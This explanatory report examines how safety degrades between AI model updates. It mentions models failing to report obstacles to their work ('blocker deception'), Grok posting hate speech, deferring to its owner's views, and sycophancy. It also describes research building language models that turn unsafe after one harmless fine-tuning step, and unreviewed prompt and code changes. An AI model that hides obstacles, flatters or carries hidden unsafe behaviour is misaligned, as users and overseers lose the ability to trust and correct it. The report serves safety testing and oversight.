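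The researchers then used a different method to build language models with a similar weakness. They trained Llama-3.2-3B both to behave well at first and to behave badly after one further training step on 32 harmless Alpaca examples. Before that step, the altered model answered 95.4% of the harmful requests in a standard test safely, close to the ordinary model's 97.5%. After it, the altered model answered only 8.5% safely, while the ordinary model answered 97.3% safely. One step on a different set of general instructions reduced the altered model's share of safe answers to 22.3%, but one step on maths problems reduced it only to 92.3%.

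This shows that such models can exist, but not that any company has released one. Bakman and colleagues created the weakness deliberately and leave open whether ordinary training ever produces it. Their unaltered models stayed safe after the single step, which is mildly reassuring, although a real update involves many more steps. The altered language models differed slightly from the unaltered ones even before the update, so a broad enough set of tests might have exposed them.

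A developer can still test the candidate after training it, but the proof shows that the developer cannot rely on the old version's test results. The risk is greatest for a company that fine-tunes a model from a supplier it does not fully trust, because the supplier could have hidden the weakness so that the company's tests on delivery would not find it.

### Protecting safety during training, and the cost

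Some remedies come from continual learning, the study of teaching a model new tasks without losing old ones. Alssum and colleagues treated safety as the old task and compared six methods. The most reliable, Dark Experience Replay, stores some safety examples with the scores that the safe model gave to possible next words. During fine-tuning, it penalises the model for departing from those scores. This keeps the refusals in training, so it could work whether the model is losing its ability to recognise harm or still recognises harm but acts on that less.

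With 250 stored examples, replay cut LLaMA2-7B's attack success rate after maths training from 66.0% to 0.5%. The model solved 22.0% of the maths problems, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Replay had a larger drawback when the researchers made a tenth of the training data harmful. It kept attack success at 2.3%, against 76.7% without replay, but the model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

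The alternatives had other weaknesses. Learning without Forgetting, which keeps the model's internal state close to that of the safe version, had a wrong-refusal rate of only 3.0% in the same conditions. But when harmful examples made up a fifth of the data, the attack success rate rose to 55.6%. With Elastic Weight Consolidation, which discourages changes to the weights that matter most for safety, the attack success rate was 44.8% even with harmless maths data.

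Bach and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no stored safety examples. It leaves out training examples with unusually large gradients and keeps those near the middle of the range. They fine-tuned three models on four harmless tasks in a row: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, filtering reduced the attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3-4B. Task performance stayed about the same or improved, but training took 51% more computation. Filtering also didn't fully prevent the damage, since a rate of 10% or 18% would still be a serious regression for a model that had started near 2% or 3%.

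A more ambitious approach is to prove in advance that an update cannot do harm. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Any combination of weights within these limits keeps the model's performance on a chosen test above a set level. Developers can then train however they like, and if an update moves a weight past its limit, the method moves it back. The guarantee holds for any new training data, but it is statistical because the researchers estimate performance from a sample.

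So far the method works only on a small scale. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on small image classifiers and on single-layer classifiers that used the frozen output of larger language models for tasks such as detecting hate speech. They did not certify a whole chat model. The calculated limits become more conservative as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers almost unable to change.

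Confining a network to its certified range can prevent useful learning, even when the network is small. In a difficult test with handwritten digits, a network confined this way reached an accuracy of only 0.20 on the second task. Accuracy rose to 0.73 when the researchers used a sample of the second task's data to choose which weights to leave free, but this helps only if a developer knows roughly what the next update will teach.

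A certificate also covers only the property the developer chose to measure, so a guarantee about refusing weapons requests would not have ruled out the flattery of April 2025.

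## Changes that skip review: prompts, settings and code

Developers know to test a model after retraining it. They may not think to test a reworded line in the system prompt, a changed setting or an update to the code around the model, though any of these can alter answers within minutes. In 2025, three such changes went wrong at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot, Grok, also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. In February and May, employees changed Grok's prompt without approval. In July, a code update restored instructions that xAI had discarded, and Grok publicly praised Hitler.

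### How change approval works

In a hypothetical case of change approval, an employee wants to add one sentence to a chatbot's system prompt: "Keep answers about medicines under 50 words."

The company keeps a record of every part of the system that can alter an answer and names an owner for each. For a chatbot, the record would include the weights, the system prompt, the reasoning-time setting and the code that assembles the model's input. If a part is missing from the record, people can change it without realising that they need approval.

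The author then gives the change a risk class, which determines the tests it needs and who must accept it. The number of conversations the change reaches and the worst it could do in any of them are better guides to its class than the size of the edit. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 was short and still lowered the tool's score on an evaluation. The medicine sentence reaches everyone and could make the chatbot leave out a warning about a dangerous combination, so it belongs in a high class. A long rewrite of the billing page may belong in the lowest class.

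A second person, who has to know the subject as well as the software, reviews the change and its test results. An engineer can confirm that the new sentence won't break the software, but may not know which medicines are dangerous together.

Software should enforce the rule, because an employee who can edit the live prompt directly can skip the review. With enforced permissions, the live system accepts a prompt only after someone other than its author has approved it. A few administrators can usually override this, so the company has to limit their number and monitor what they do.

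Some changes are too urgent to review first, such as OpenAI's late-night edit to ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025. An emergency process lets staff on duty make such a change immediately and requires a full review soon afterwards. Without that review, employees would learn that the easiest way to release a change is to call it urgent.

An audit log records each change, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. This helps investigators find the cause of a regression. If people can't edit the log, it also discourages them from acting alone, though it doesn't stop them from making a bad change.

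A risky change can escape this process in three main ways. Its author may class it as minor and send it down a quick route. Someone with direct access to the live system may skip the process, with or without bad intentions. Or the rule may not cover the part of the system being changed, so the change goes unreviewed even though everyone follows the rule. Making every review slower and stricter would not necessarily help, because it would give people more reason to class their changes as minor or skip the process.

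### February 2025: one employee edits the prompt

In February 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 3, users on X noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

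The instruction led Grok to leave out criticism of two powerful men, which made its answers less honest. It did not make Grok produce disallowed content, so this was not a content-safety regression in the strict sense, but the case shows that a single employee could change what Grok told the public.

Babuschkin blamed the mistake on the employee, who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". This is a weak explanation for a control failure, because every fast-growing company has new employees, and enforced permissions would have stopped the edit regardless of culture.

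He also said that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompt and xAI reverted the change as soon as they pointed it out. Publishing the prompt did help, but only after the change had gone live, and it helped because the instruction was a plain sentence that named Musk and Trump. Few users would have objected to a vaguer instruction with a similar effect, such as one to prefer sources that avoid personal criticism.

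### May 2025: someone gets round the review

Three months later, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X began to raise false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. xAI traced this to an edit made to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to its statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). xAI said the edit, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its policies and values. The company did not disclose who made the edit.

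Grok told users that its prompt instructed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to mention it even in response to unrelated queries. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* warns that Grok is not a reliable source on this, since language models often make things up. But Grok had described its instructions correctly in February, and this description fits the replies users saw.

By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes. The company said in a statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), that this process "was circumvented in this incident". The right remedy depended on how this happened. If the employee edited the live prompt directly, xAI needed tighter permissions. If a colleague approved the edit without reading it, xAI needed better reviewers. If the employee used an emergency route, xAI needed to review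 such edits soon afterwards. Without this detail, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had chosen correctly.

According to IT-Online, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that its automated systems had missed.

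Another answer from the same week raised doubts about xAI's explanation. When asked how many Jews the Nazis had killed, Grok said it was sceptical of the figure of six million because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI blamed this on the unauthorised edit too. In July, 14 senators and two House members objected in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that xAI had dismissed other antisemitic comments in the same way.

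Another possible cause is the prompt that xAI published that week, which told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, as Newsday reported. A model that follows this instruction too literally might well question a death toll that historians have established. If so, part of the problem was in text that xAI had approved, and tighter permissions would not have fixed that part. The company could have tested this by asking Grok the same question many times with and without each instruction.

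### July 2025: new code revives old instructions

Grok had a content-safety regression in July 2025. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On 8 July the bot on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested in detail how to break into a user's house and assault him. Members of Congress wrote that it repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.

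xAI's explanation appears at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model receives its input. The update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, which are instructions that developers have stopped using but not deleted. It was live for 16 hours.

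A code change can bring old prompt text back into use, as this invented example shows. A reply bot's input usually consists of several pieces, such as a general prompt, rules for the social network and the posts in the thread. Suppose the code contains two versions of the network rules and uses the old version only when a certain setting is missing. The setting is always there, so everyone forgets about the old version. An engineer then renames the setting during a tidy-up, the code no longer finds it, and every reply uses the old rules. A reviewer of this edit sees only a renamed setting, and nothing about how the bot should speak. xAI did not describe its fault in this much detail, so the mechanism may have been different.

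xAI ran ablations to find the harmful instructions, removing one part at a time to see whether the problem went away. It identified three passages. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging.

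None of these passages mentions Jews or Hitler, and in a thread about football they might only have made Grok livelier. But anyone on X can post in a thread, so an instruction to match the thread's tone lets the most hateful participants set the tone of Grok's reply. xAI found that the instructions had made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

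#### What xAI says it tested

In August 2025 Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, answered questions from a group of House members. Jewish Insider, which obtained her letter, reports that she called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said that xAI runs "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok. The article names no test, score or pass mark, so it does not show what xAI had checked before the July update.

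Lim also wrote that the company had not changed the model's weights, training data or fine-tuning. The fault was confined to the "integration layer", the code that connects the model to X. xAI had similarly said in July that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a post quoted in *xAI apologizes for Grok's 'horrific behavior'*.

These statements suggest how the update got past review. If xAI's evaluations covered only the model, they would have given the same results before and after the update, because the update didn't change the model. If they covered the whole bot, then either nobody ran them on this update or they included no hateful threads. Lim described the bug as a sharp deviation from the company's rigorous processes, which fits best with the update having skipped them.

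#### Why the promises of May did not prevent it

In May, xAI promised additional checks on employees who modify the prompt. In July, by the company's account, the harmful text came in through a code update. An engineer could have had that update reviewed as ordinary code without breaking the promise. The change approval rule covered only the prompt document, but it needed to cover everything that determines which instructions reach the model.

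Publishing the prompts failed to help for a similar reason. The public could comment on the text xAI published, but had no reason to look for discarded instructions that the code had put back.

The monitoring team seems to have been slow. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. would put the shutdown at about 3 p.m. the next day, and Engadget reports that the replies stopped only that evening. xAI says it noticed the bad responses in the morning, so the bot kept posting for at least three more hours. Round-the-clock monitoring should have caught the problem overnight, unless the hateful replies were rare until people on X woke up and began to provoke them.

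A filter on outgoing posts could have blocked the replies, whatever their cause. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The wording implies that xAI previously had no such filter, or only a weak one.

After the incident, xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and, according to Lim, introduced more testing before release. Deleting unused instructions is a sensible precaution because a code change can't then reactivate them by mistake. A more general safeguard is to compare the complete instructions that reach the model with the last version a reviewer approved, and to stop the release if they differ. This would catch a changed instruction whether the change came from an employee, a renamed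 setting or a fault in the code.

#### Doubts about the explanation

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation that the July posts were a bug "a flimsy excuse" and traces the problem to Musk's efforts to give Grok his own political stance. Musk had said that he wanted to train the model on "politically incorrect facts". After the fix, Grok's prompt still told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them. xAI had removed an instruction to offend without fear but kept a milder one with a similar purpose. This makes it less likely that the removed instruction was unrelated to the company's aims, though it doesn't show that the July update was deliberate.

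Three House members, Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer, led a letter to Musk on 10 July, before xAI had explained the posts. They asked why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the posts reflected "biases or patterns embedded in its training data and model weights". xAI's ablations are only a partial answer. They may show which instructions set off the behaviour, but a model with robust safety training should refuse to praise Hitler even when its prompt tells it to be blunt and match the tone of a thread. Testing the same three passages on other companies' models would help show how much of the fault lay in Grok itself. Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which an instruction to mirror users does not easily explain.

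The 16 members of Congress who wrote on 21 July asked what xAI had done to keep its promises from May, and whether the May and July updates had followed a different process from others. They also asked whether anyone had seen signs of antisemitism before either release. If someone had, the failure was the decision to launch, as with ChatGPT in April 2025, rather than a missed review.

Other critics were more worried about changes that xAI might approve. In July a group of Jewish House Democrats wrote to the defence secretary about a $200 million contract for a government version of Grok, asking whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" it. A second reviewer can stop an employee who acts alone, but may not be able to stop the owner, who can dismiss the reviewer. A critic quoted by Newsday had made a similar point in May, saying in effect that the people in charge of such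 systems could manipulate the truth "awfully easily". Neither criticism shows that Musk ordered any of the three changes, and Babuschkin had said that Musk was not involved in the February one.

To its credit, xAI within days disclosed the time of the update, the passages responsible and the length of the incident. Suozzi thanked the company for a thorough response to his letter but warned that firms racing to build the most successful product have to be vigilant about bias.

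### How a data file crashed Windows computers

Conventional software companies have also used a lighter process for changes they did not regard as code. On 19 July 2024 an update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed Windows computers around the world. The failure did not involve a language model, but CrowdStrike has described its controls in much more detail than xAI has.

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, includes a sensor, which is a program that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. The company can change what the sensor does by releasing new code or by sending it new detection rules from the cloud. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these rules as "configuration data", not code. Each new Windows version of the sensor went through long-running tests, stress tests with deliberate faults, and an outside certification programme.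 But a new rule could go out after an automatic validator had checked it.

The template for one kind of rule had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the early rules all used a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in field 21. The validator passed it because it was written to expect all 21 values from the sensor. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

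In its first review of the outage, CrowdStrike (2024) explained that it had trusted the update because of the validator, tests of the template done before March, and the success of four earlier rules, one released in March and three in April.

The root-cause analysis confirms that CrowdStrike had not released these rules in stages. One of its six findings is that each new rule "should be deployed in a staged rollout". CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small canary group and then to successively larger groups, waiting at each step to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where to receive the rules. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online ten days after the crash.

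Calling the rules data was technically correct, but it was no guide to how much damage they could do. The same is true of calling a system prompt text. The validator checked the new rule against an incorrect description of the sensor. Only running the rule in the actual sensor would have exposed the fault. The validator was similar to an evaluation that tests a language model without the code around it.

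A crashed computer is easy to detect, so even a small canary group would probably have revealed the problem within minutes. But a chatbot that gives worse advice to people in distress keeps running normally, so a staged release will reveal the problem only if someone is checking the answers.

### An early GPT-4 test in India

A company can also lose control of a change because a partner has direct access to the model. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before they were first released or used in another product. Microsoft later wrote that this process had covered several frontier models, including GPT-4.

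An early version of GPT-4 reached the public without that review. Microsoft tested it in India in 2022 through its Bing search engine, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the incident in a US federal court in 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

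The episode also shows why the people who oversee a company need to hear about breaches of its rules. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, learned of it when an employee asked her about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings, according to a New Yorker passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said that the missed review was "kind of completely ignored".

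It is unclear whether the test harmed anyone. Campbell testified that the model did not present a huge risk, but that she wanted strong precedents set before the technology became more powerful. Semafor reported that early testers had complained about Sydney, Microsoft's code name for its chatbot. But Microsoft said at the time that it had begun testing the chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", so the complaints may have had nothing to do with GPT-4. The case is therefore better evidence about the approval process than about safety. The two companies had agreed on a review, but Microsoft evidently had the technical means to release the model without one.

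### What published prompts can and cannot reveal

After the July incident, xAI again published Grok's new prompt on GitHub. Outsiders can read the exact wording of a published prompt, and GitHub's public history shows when the company changed it. Journalists and researchers can then compare a developer's explanation with its edits.

Willison (2025) found the edits that xAI made to Grok 4's prompt in response to two faults. xAI had launched the model just after the "MechaHitler" posts. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web, found the meme about those posts and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on a subject, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. In one edit, xAI told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In another, xAI told it not to search for or trust outside sources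 about its own identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because the original wording had not been enough.

The same example shows how little a prompt can reveal about the model. xAI said Grok 4 had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions of its own and should therefore align itself with the company. If that is right, the habit came from training, and someone reading the prompt beforehand would have had no particular reason to expect it. xAI discloses little about Grok's training data or alignment methods, according to The Decoder. An instruction's effect is also hard to predict from its wording. xAI itself had to run experiments to find out which passages had caused the July posts.

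A published prompt also leaves out much of what the model receives, including search results, the posts in a thread and anything the code adds. It doesn't prove that the live system uses the same text, because an employee might edit the live prompt directly without changing the public copy. To rule this out, the developer could make the bot load its prompt only from the public copy, or let an independent auditor compare the two. The public history also may not show who approved an edit, why they wanted it or what tests they ran.

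If the developer sells access to the model separately, outsiders can also give it the published prompt, send it the same posts that the live bot has answered, and compare the replies. They would need many samples because a model's answers vary. A large and consistent difference would suggest that something unpublished is affecting the live bot, such as a filter, a different version of the model or old instructions.

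## Testing the new version against the old one

Unlike outsiders, a developer can compare the old and new versions' answers to the same messages before release. This is the most direct way to catch a new version that training has made less likely to refuse harmful requests. But harmful answers are fairly rare even in tests designed to provoke them, so a real regression can be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

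### How a regression suite works

A regression suite is a fixed set of test conversations and the software that runs and scores them. The safety team sorts the prompts by type of harm, such as hate, self-harm or sexual content involving minors. Many prompts come from conversations that an earlier version handled badly, and others come from experts or red teaming. The suite also needs harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, to catch unjustified refusals.

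The team has to keep the test prompts out of training, or a good score may only show that the model has seen similar examples. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test with malicious instructions hidden in simulated emails. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.575 and its successor, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored 0.997. But the test examples came from the same data as the training examples, and OpenAI warned that the result did not show how the model would handle new attacks.

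Both versions answer every prompt with the same system prompt and reasoning time. Because answers vary at random, the team collects several for each prompt. Ten answers to each of 200 prompts are weaker evidence than one answer to each of 2,000 prompts, because a model that handles a prompt badly once will often do so again. A team that treats the 2,000 answers to 200 prompts as independent will overstate the precision of its results. OpenAI acknowledged a related limitation in its tests of GPT-5.2's capabilities. Its confidence intervals reflected the randomness in the model's attempts at each problem, but not all the variation between problems, so they could be too narrow for very small tests.

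A second language model, the grader, reads each answer alongside the developer's policy and marks it acceptable or not. A category's pass rate is the share of its answers marked acceptable. People should check a sample of the grader's marks.

Finally, the developer applies a rule to the pass rates to decide whether to release or block the candidate. The rule may set a minimum for each category, limit how far the candidate can fall below the current version, or both. OpenAI has referred to rules of this kind without giving the figures. It wrote that GPT-5.2 met its "safety launch requirements" in a test of images related to self-harm. In its card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, it described the results as "within requirements for this type of model".

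### When a difference is more than chance

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the category of sexual content involving minors, the pass rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, from 0.966 to 0.941, but the share of unacceptable answers rose by about 74%, from 3.4% to 5.9%. The test prompts are deliberately hard, so failures are far less common in ordinary conversations.

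Chance alone could produce a drop of this size if the test is small. Suppose each version answers *n* prompts once, and call the pass rates *p*₁ for the old version and *p*₂ for the new one. If the two sets of answers are independent, the difference and its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one run of the test to another, are:

- difference: *d* = *p*₂ − *p*₁
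- standard error: SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

Dividing *d* by SE gives *z*. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5% of the time if the versions were equally safe.

OpenAI does not give the number of prompts behind the two scores, so the sample sizes here are invented. With 200 prompts for each version, the standard error is 0.021 and *z* is about 1.2 in magnitude, so the fall is not significant. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.0094 and *z* is about 2.7, so the fall is significant. The same 74% rise in failures could therefore count as noise in a small test and as a regression in a larger one. A developer that wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size needs about 1,100 prompts for each version in this category alone.

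A paired comparison can do better with fewer prompts. Some prompts are hard for any model and others are easy, and this variation adds noise when the two versions answer different prompts. If both answer the same prompts, the developer can ignore those on which the versions agree and count only the ones that changed. Let *b* be the number of prompts that the old version passed and the new one failed, and *c* the number that went the other way. Then:

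- difference: *d* = −(*b* − *c*)/*n*
- standard error: SE = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n*

In an invented test with 400 prompts, the old version passes 386 and the new one passes 376. The formula for independent samples gives a *z* of 1.7, which is not significant. But if the new version fails 12 prompts that the old one passed, and passes only 2 that the old one failed, the paired formula gives a *z* of 2.7, which is significant. Both versions also fail another 12 prompts, which don't help show which version is safer. The 14 prompts with changed results also give the safety team a short list of conversations to read.

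Testing many categories makes false alarms more likely. If a candidate is exactly as safe as the current version, each category still has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. With nine independent categories, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A developer that blocked every candidate that showed a significant difference would reject more than a third of its harmless updates.

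The usual remedy is a stricter standard for each category. Dividing the 5% among nine categories raises the required *z* to about 2.8, but the fall from 0.966 to 0.941 would then not be significant, even with 1,000 prompts. It is better to rerun the affected category with new prompts after an alarm, because a real regression should reappear and chance is unlikely to produce the same loss twice.

### What OpenAI's comparisons show

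OpenAI publishes pass rates for successive versions in its system cards. The table shows some of the largest or most serious drops in these rates, so it is not a representative sample of all the results. The last column compares the share of unacceptable answers for the old and new versions.

| New version | Category | Old pass rate | New pass rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Mental health | 0.944 | 0.883 | 2.1 times as many |
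| GPT-5.1 Instant | Emotional reliance | 0.986 | 0.945 | 3.9 times |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Hate | 0.897 | 0.802 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Harassment | 0.836 | 0.770 | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.5 | Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.941 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5 | Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.5 | Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5 | Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | From none to 7.5% |

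The results for GPT-5.1 Instant depend heavily on which earlier version is the baseline. OpenAI compared it with two versions of GPT-5 Instant, from August and October 2025. It beat the August version in every category but did worse than the October version on sexual content, violence, mental health and emotional reliance. The October version is the more relevant baseline because people were using it when GPT-5.1 replaced it. OpenAI called the losses on mental health and emotional reliance slight, a word that describes the change in pass rates better than the change in failures.

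An overall verdict can also hide large changes in both directions. OpenAI described the GPT-5.2 models as generally on par with GPT-5.1 or better, but for the Instant model, five of the eleven categories improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. The share of unacceptable answers about mental health fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, while the share involving hate nearly doubled. Developers can't tell from an average whether that trade is acceptable, because they have to judge which harms matter more.

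GPT-5.5's pass rate fell in six of nine categories. OpenAI wrote that the regressions were not statistically significant "for most categories", which implies that at least one was, but it did not say which. It investigated the fall on hate and found that it came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than its predecessor in eight of twelve categories and better in three, and OpenAI again judged it generally on par. If each of those eleven changes were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more would be falls about 11% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a general decline.

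Some of the tests are probably very small. In the August 2026 table for ChatGPT's models, OpenAI gives six scores for extremism, and each matches a whole number of acceptable answers out of 53. If the test has 53 prompts, the previous model's 0.943 means 50 acceptable answers and GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.906 means 48. The scores for hate fit a test of 57 prompts in the same way. This is an inference from rounded decimals, but if it is right, a single answer moves the extremism score by almost two points. With 53 independent prompts for each version, the pass rate would have to fall from 0.943 to about 0.82, tripling the failures, for the drop to be statistically significant. OpenAI's finding of no significant difference on extremism therefore rules out only a very large regression.

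The GPT-6 models, released in September 2026, show fewer losses. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better on its hard prompts, and that the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed comparably to their predecessors. Luna scored lower on sexual content involving minors and Sol on extremism, but neither drop was significant. Both models fell more clearly on a test of cybersecurity requests from real chats, Sol to 0.957 from its predecessor's 0.983 and Luna to 0.951 from 0.986. OpenAI called these regressions modest and pointed to its other safeguards, but Sol's shortfall from a perfect score was 2.5 times its predecessor's, and Luna's was 3.5 times.

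An outside comparison caught a larger loss before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model with requests for help evading biological screening and described the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With OpenAI's system-level filters switched off, earlier models had refused such requests, but an early variant of the new model rarely did. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received an updated variant on 6 November, which refused every request. SecureBio says the variants it tested shared the same underlying model and differed in their safeguard configurations, which suggests that OpenAI fixed the problem without retraining.

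Every variant with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so a test of the complete system would have found nothing wrong. The model's missing refusals would have mattered only when the filters failed. A developer therefore needs to test both the model alone and the complete system.

### Requiring proof that the candidate is no worse

If a release rule blocks only statistically significant regressions, a developer that tests fewer prompts is less likely to find one, and its candidates pass more easily. Drug researchers face the same problem when they compare a new treatment with an existing one. They use a non-inferiority test, which the new treatment passes only if there is enough evidence that it is not appreciably worse.

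The developer first chooses a margin, the largest loss it would tolerate. It then calculates a confidence interval for the difference in pass rates, and the candidate passes only if the interval excludes losses of that size or larger. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the pass rate falls from 0.966 to 0.961. With 200 independent prompts for each version, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is a loss of 3.6 points, so the candidate fails. With 2,000 prompts, the lower end is a loss of 1.5 points, so the candidate passes. Because a small test now delays the release, the developer has a reason to collect more data.

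The method needs about 1,000 prompts for each version to give a candidate that is exactly as safe as the current version an 80% chance of passing in one category. The candidate's chance of passing in all of nine independent categories would then be only 13%. Developers can reduce the number of prompts with paired comparisons, or reserve this standard for the most serious harms. They also have to choose the margins before they see the results, since a team under pressure to launch could otherwise pick a margin that its candidate meets. A margin of 2 percentage points is probably too generous for sexual content involving minors, where it would let the failure rate rise from 3.4% to 5.4%.

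Losses within the margin can still add up, because each new version becomes the baseline for the next. If five updates in a row each lose one percentage point, a pass rate of 0.966 falls to 0.916 and failures more than double. A fixed minimum pass rate prevents this. With a minimum of 0.95, the second update would have failed, even though it scored only one point below the first.

ChatGPT's scores for sexual content involving minors show how comparing a new version only with the previous one can miss a larger decline. OpenAI reports scores of 0.991 for the May 2026 update of GPT-5.5 Instant, 0.939 for the June update and 0.922 for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. It compared Sol only with the June update and found no significant difference, but failures had risen from 0.9% to 7.8% since the May update. A minimum score of 0.95 would have flagged both later versions.

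Some of this decline may be chance, since the best of several scores is likely to be partly luck. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.829, so the August model still did better than that. A floor also needs a fixed set of prompts and a fixed grader. When a developer replaces either, it can run an old reference version on the new test and reset the floor from that result. Otherwise it may loosen the standard without noticing.

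### Gaps in the tests

A regression suite can only detect losses in the categories it covers. OpenAI has kept adding tests since it missed sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its card for an October update, lists a new mental health benchmark and a test of "blocker deception", in which a model fails to mention an obstacle to its work. The blocker deception test also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

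Categories can disappear from the published tables too. The GPT-5.2 table has rows for harassment and personal data, but the August 2026 table for ChatGPT has neither, so readers can't use it to check whether OpenAI fixed GPT-5.2 Instant's lower score on harassment.

Old tests also become too easy. Researchers call a test saturated when nearly every version passes nearly every prompt. A saturated test can still detect a collapse in safety, but it no longer separates a good model from a slightly better one. OpenAI introduced its current set of hard prompts because the earlier tests were saturated. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI also removed jailbreak examples on which all its models, including GPT-4o, had consistently been safe. Removing them makes sense for measuring progress, but they could show a candidate losing an ability that every earlier version had. A developer can keep the easy prompts in a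 separate set and treat any failure on them as serious.

Replacing easy prompts with known failures biases the comparison toward the new version, because the suite then contains many prompts that the old version handles badly and few that only the new version would get wrong. In a test with stored jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the most severe biological requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. OpenAI says it expected Sol's low score because attacking models had generated the prompts to break earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes the improvement more credible. But the attacks targeted Astra's predecessors, so Astra also needed to be tested with new ones, as Mitra's results for Gemma 3 suggest. OpenAI searched for new attacks, found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with hacking, and added protections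 against them.

### When the grader is wrong

A grader that makes the same mistakes with both versions tends to hide a regression. Suppose it misses 20% of unacceptable answers and wrongly fails 2% of acceptable ones. If the true failure rate rises from 3.4% to 5.9%, the measured rate rises from 4.7% to 6.6%. The measured increase is 42% rather than 74%, so the developer needs more prompts to detect it.

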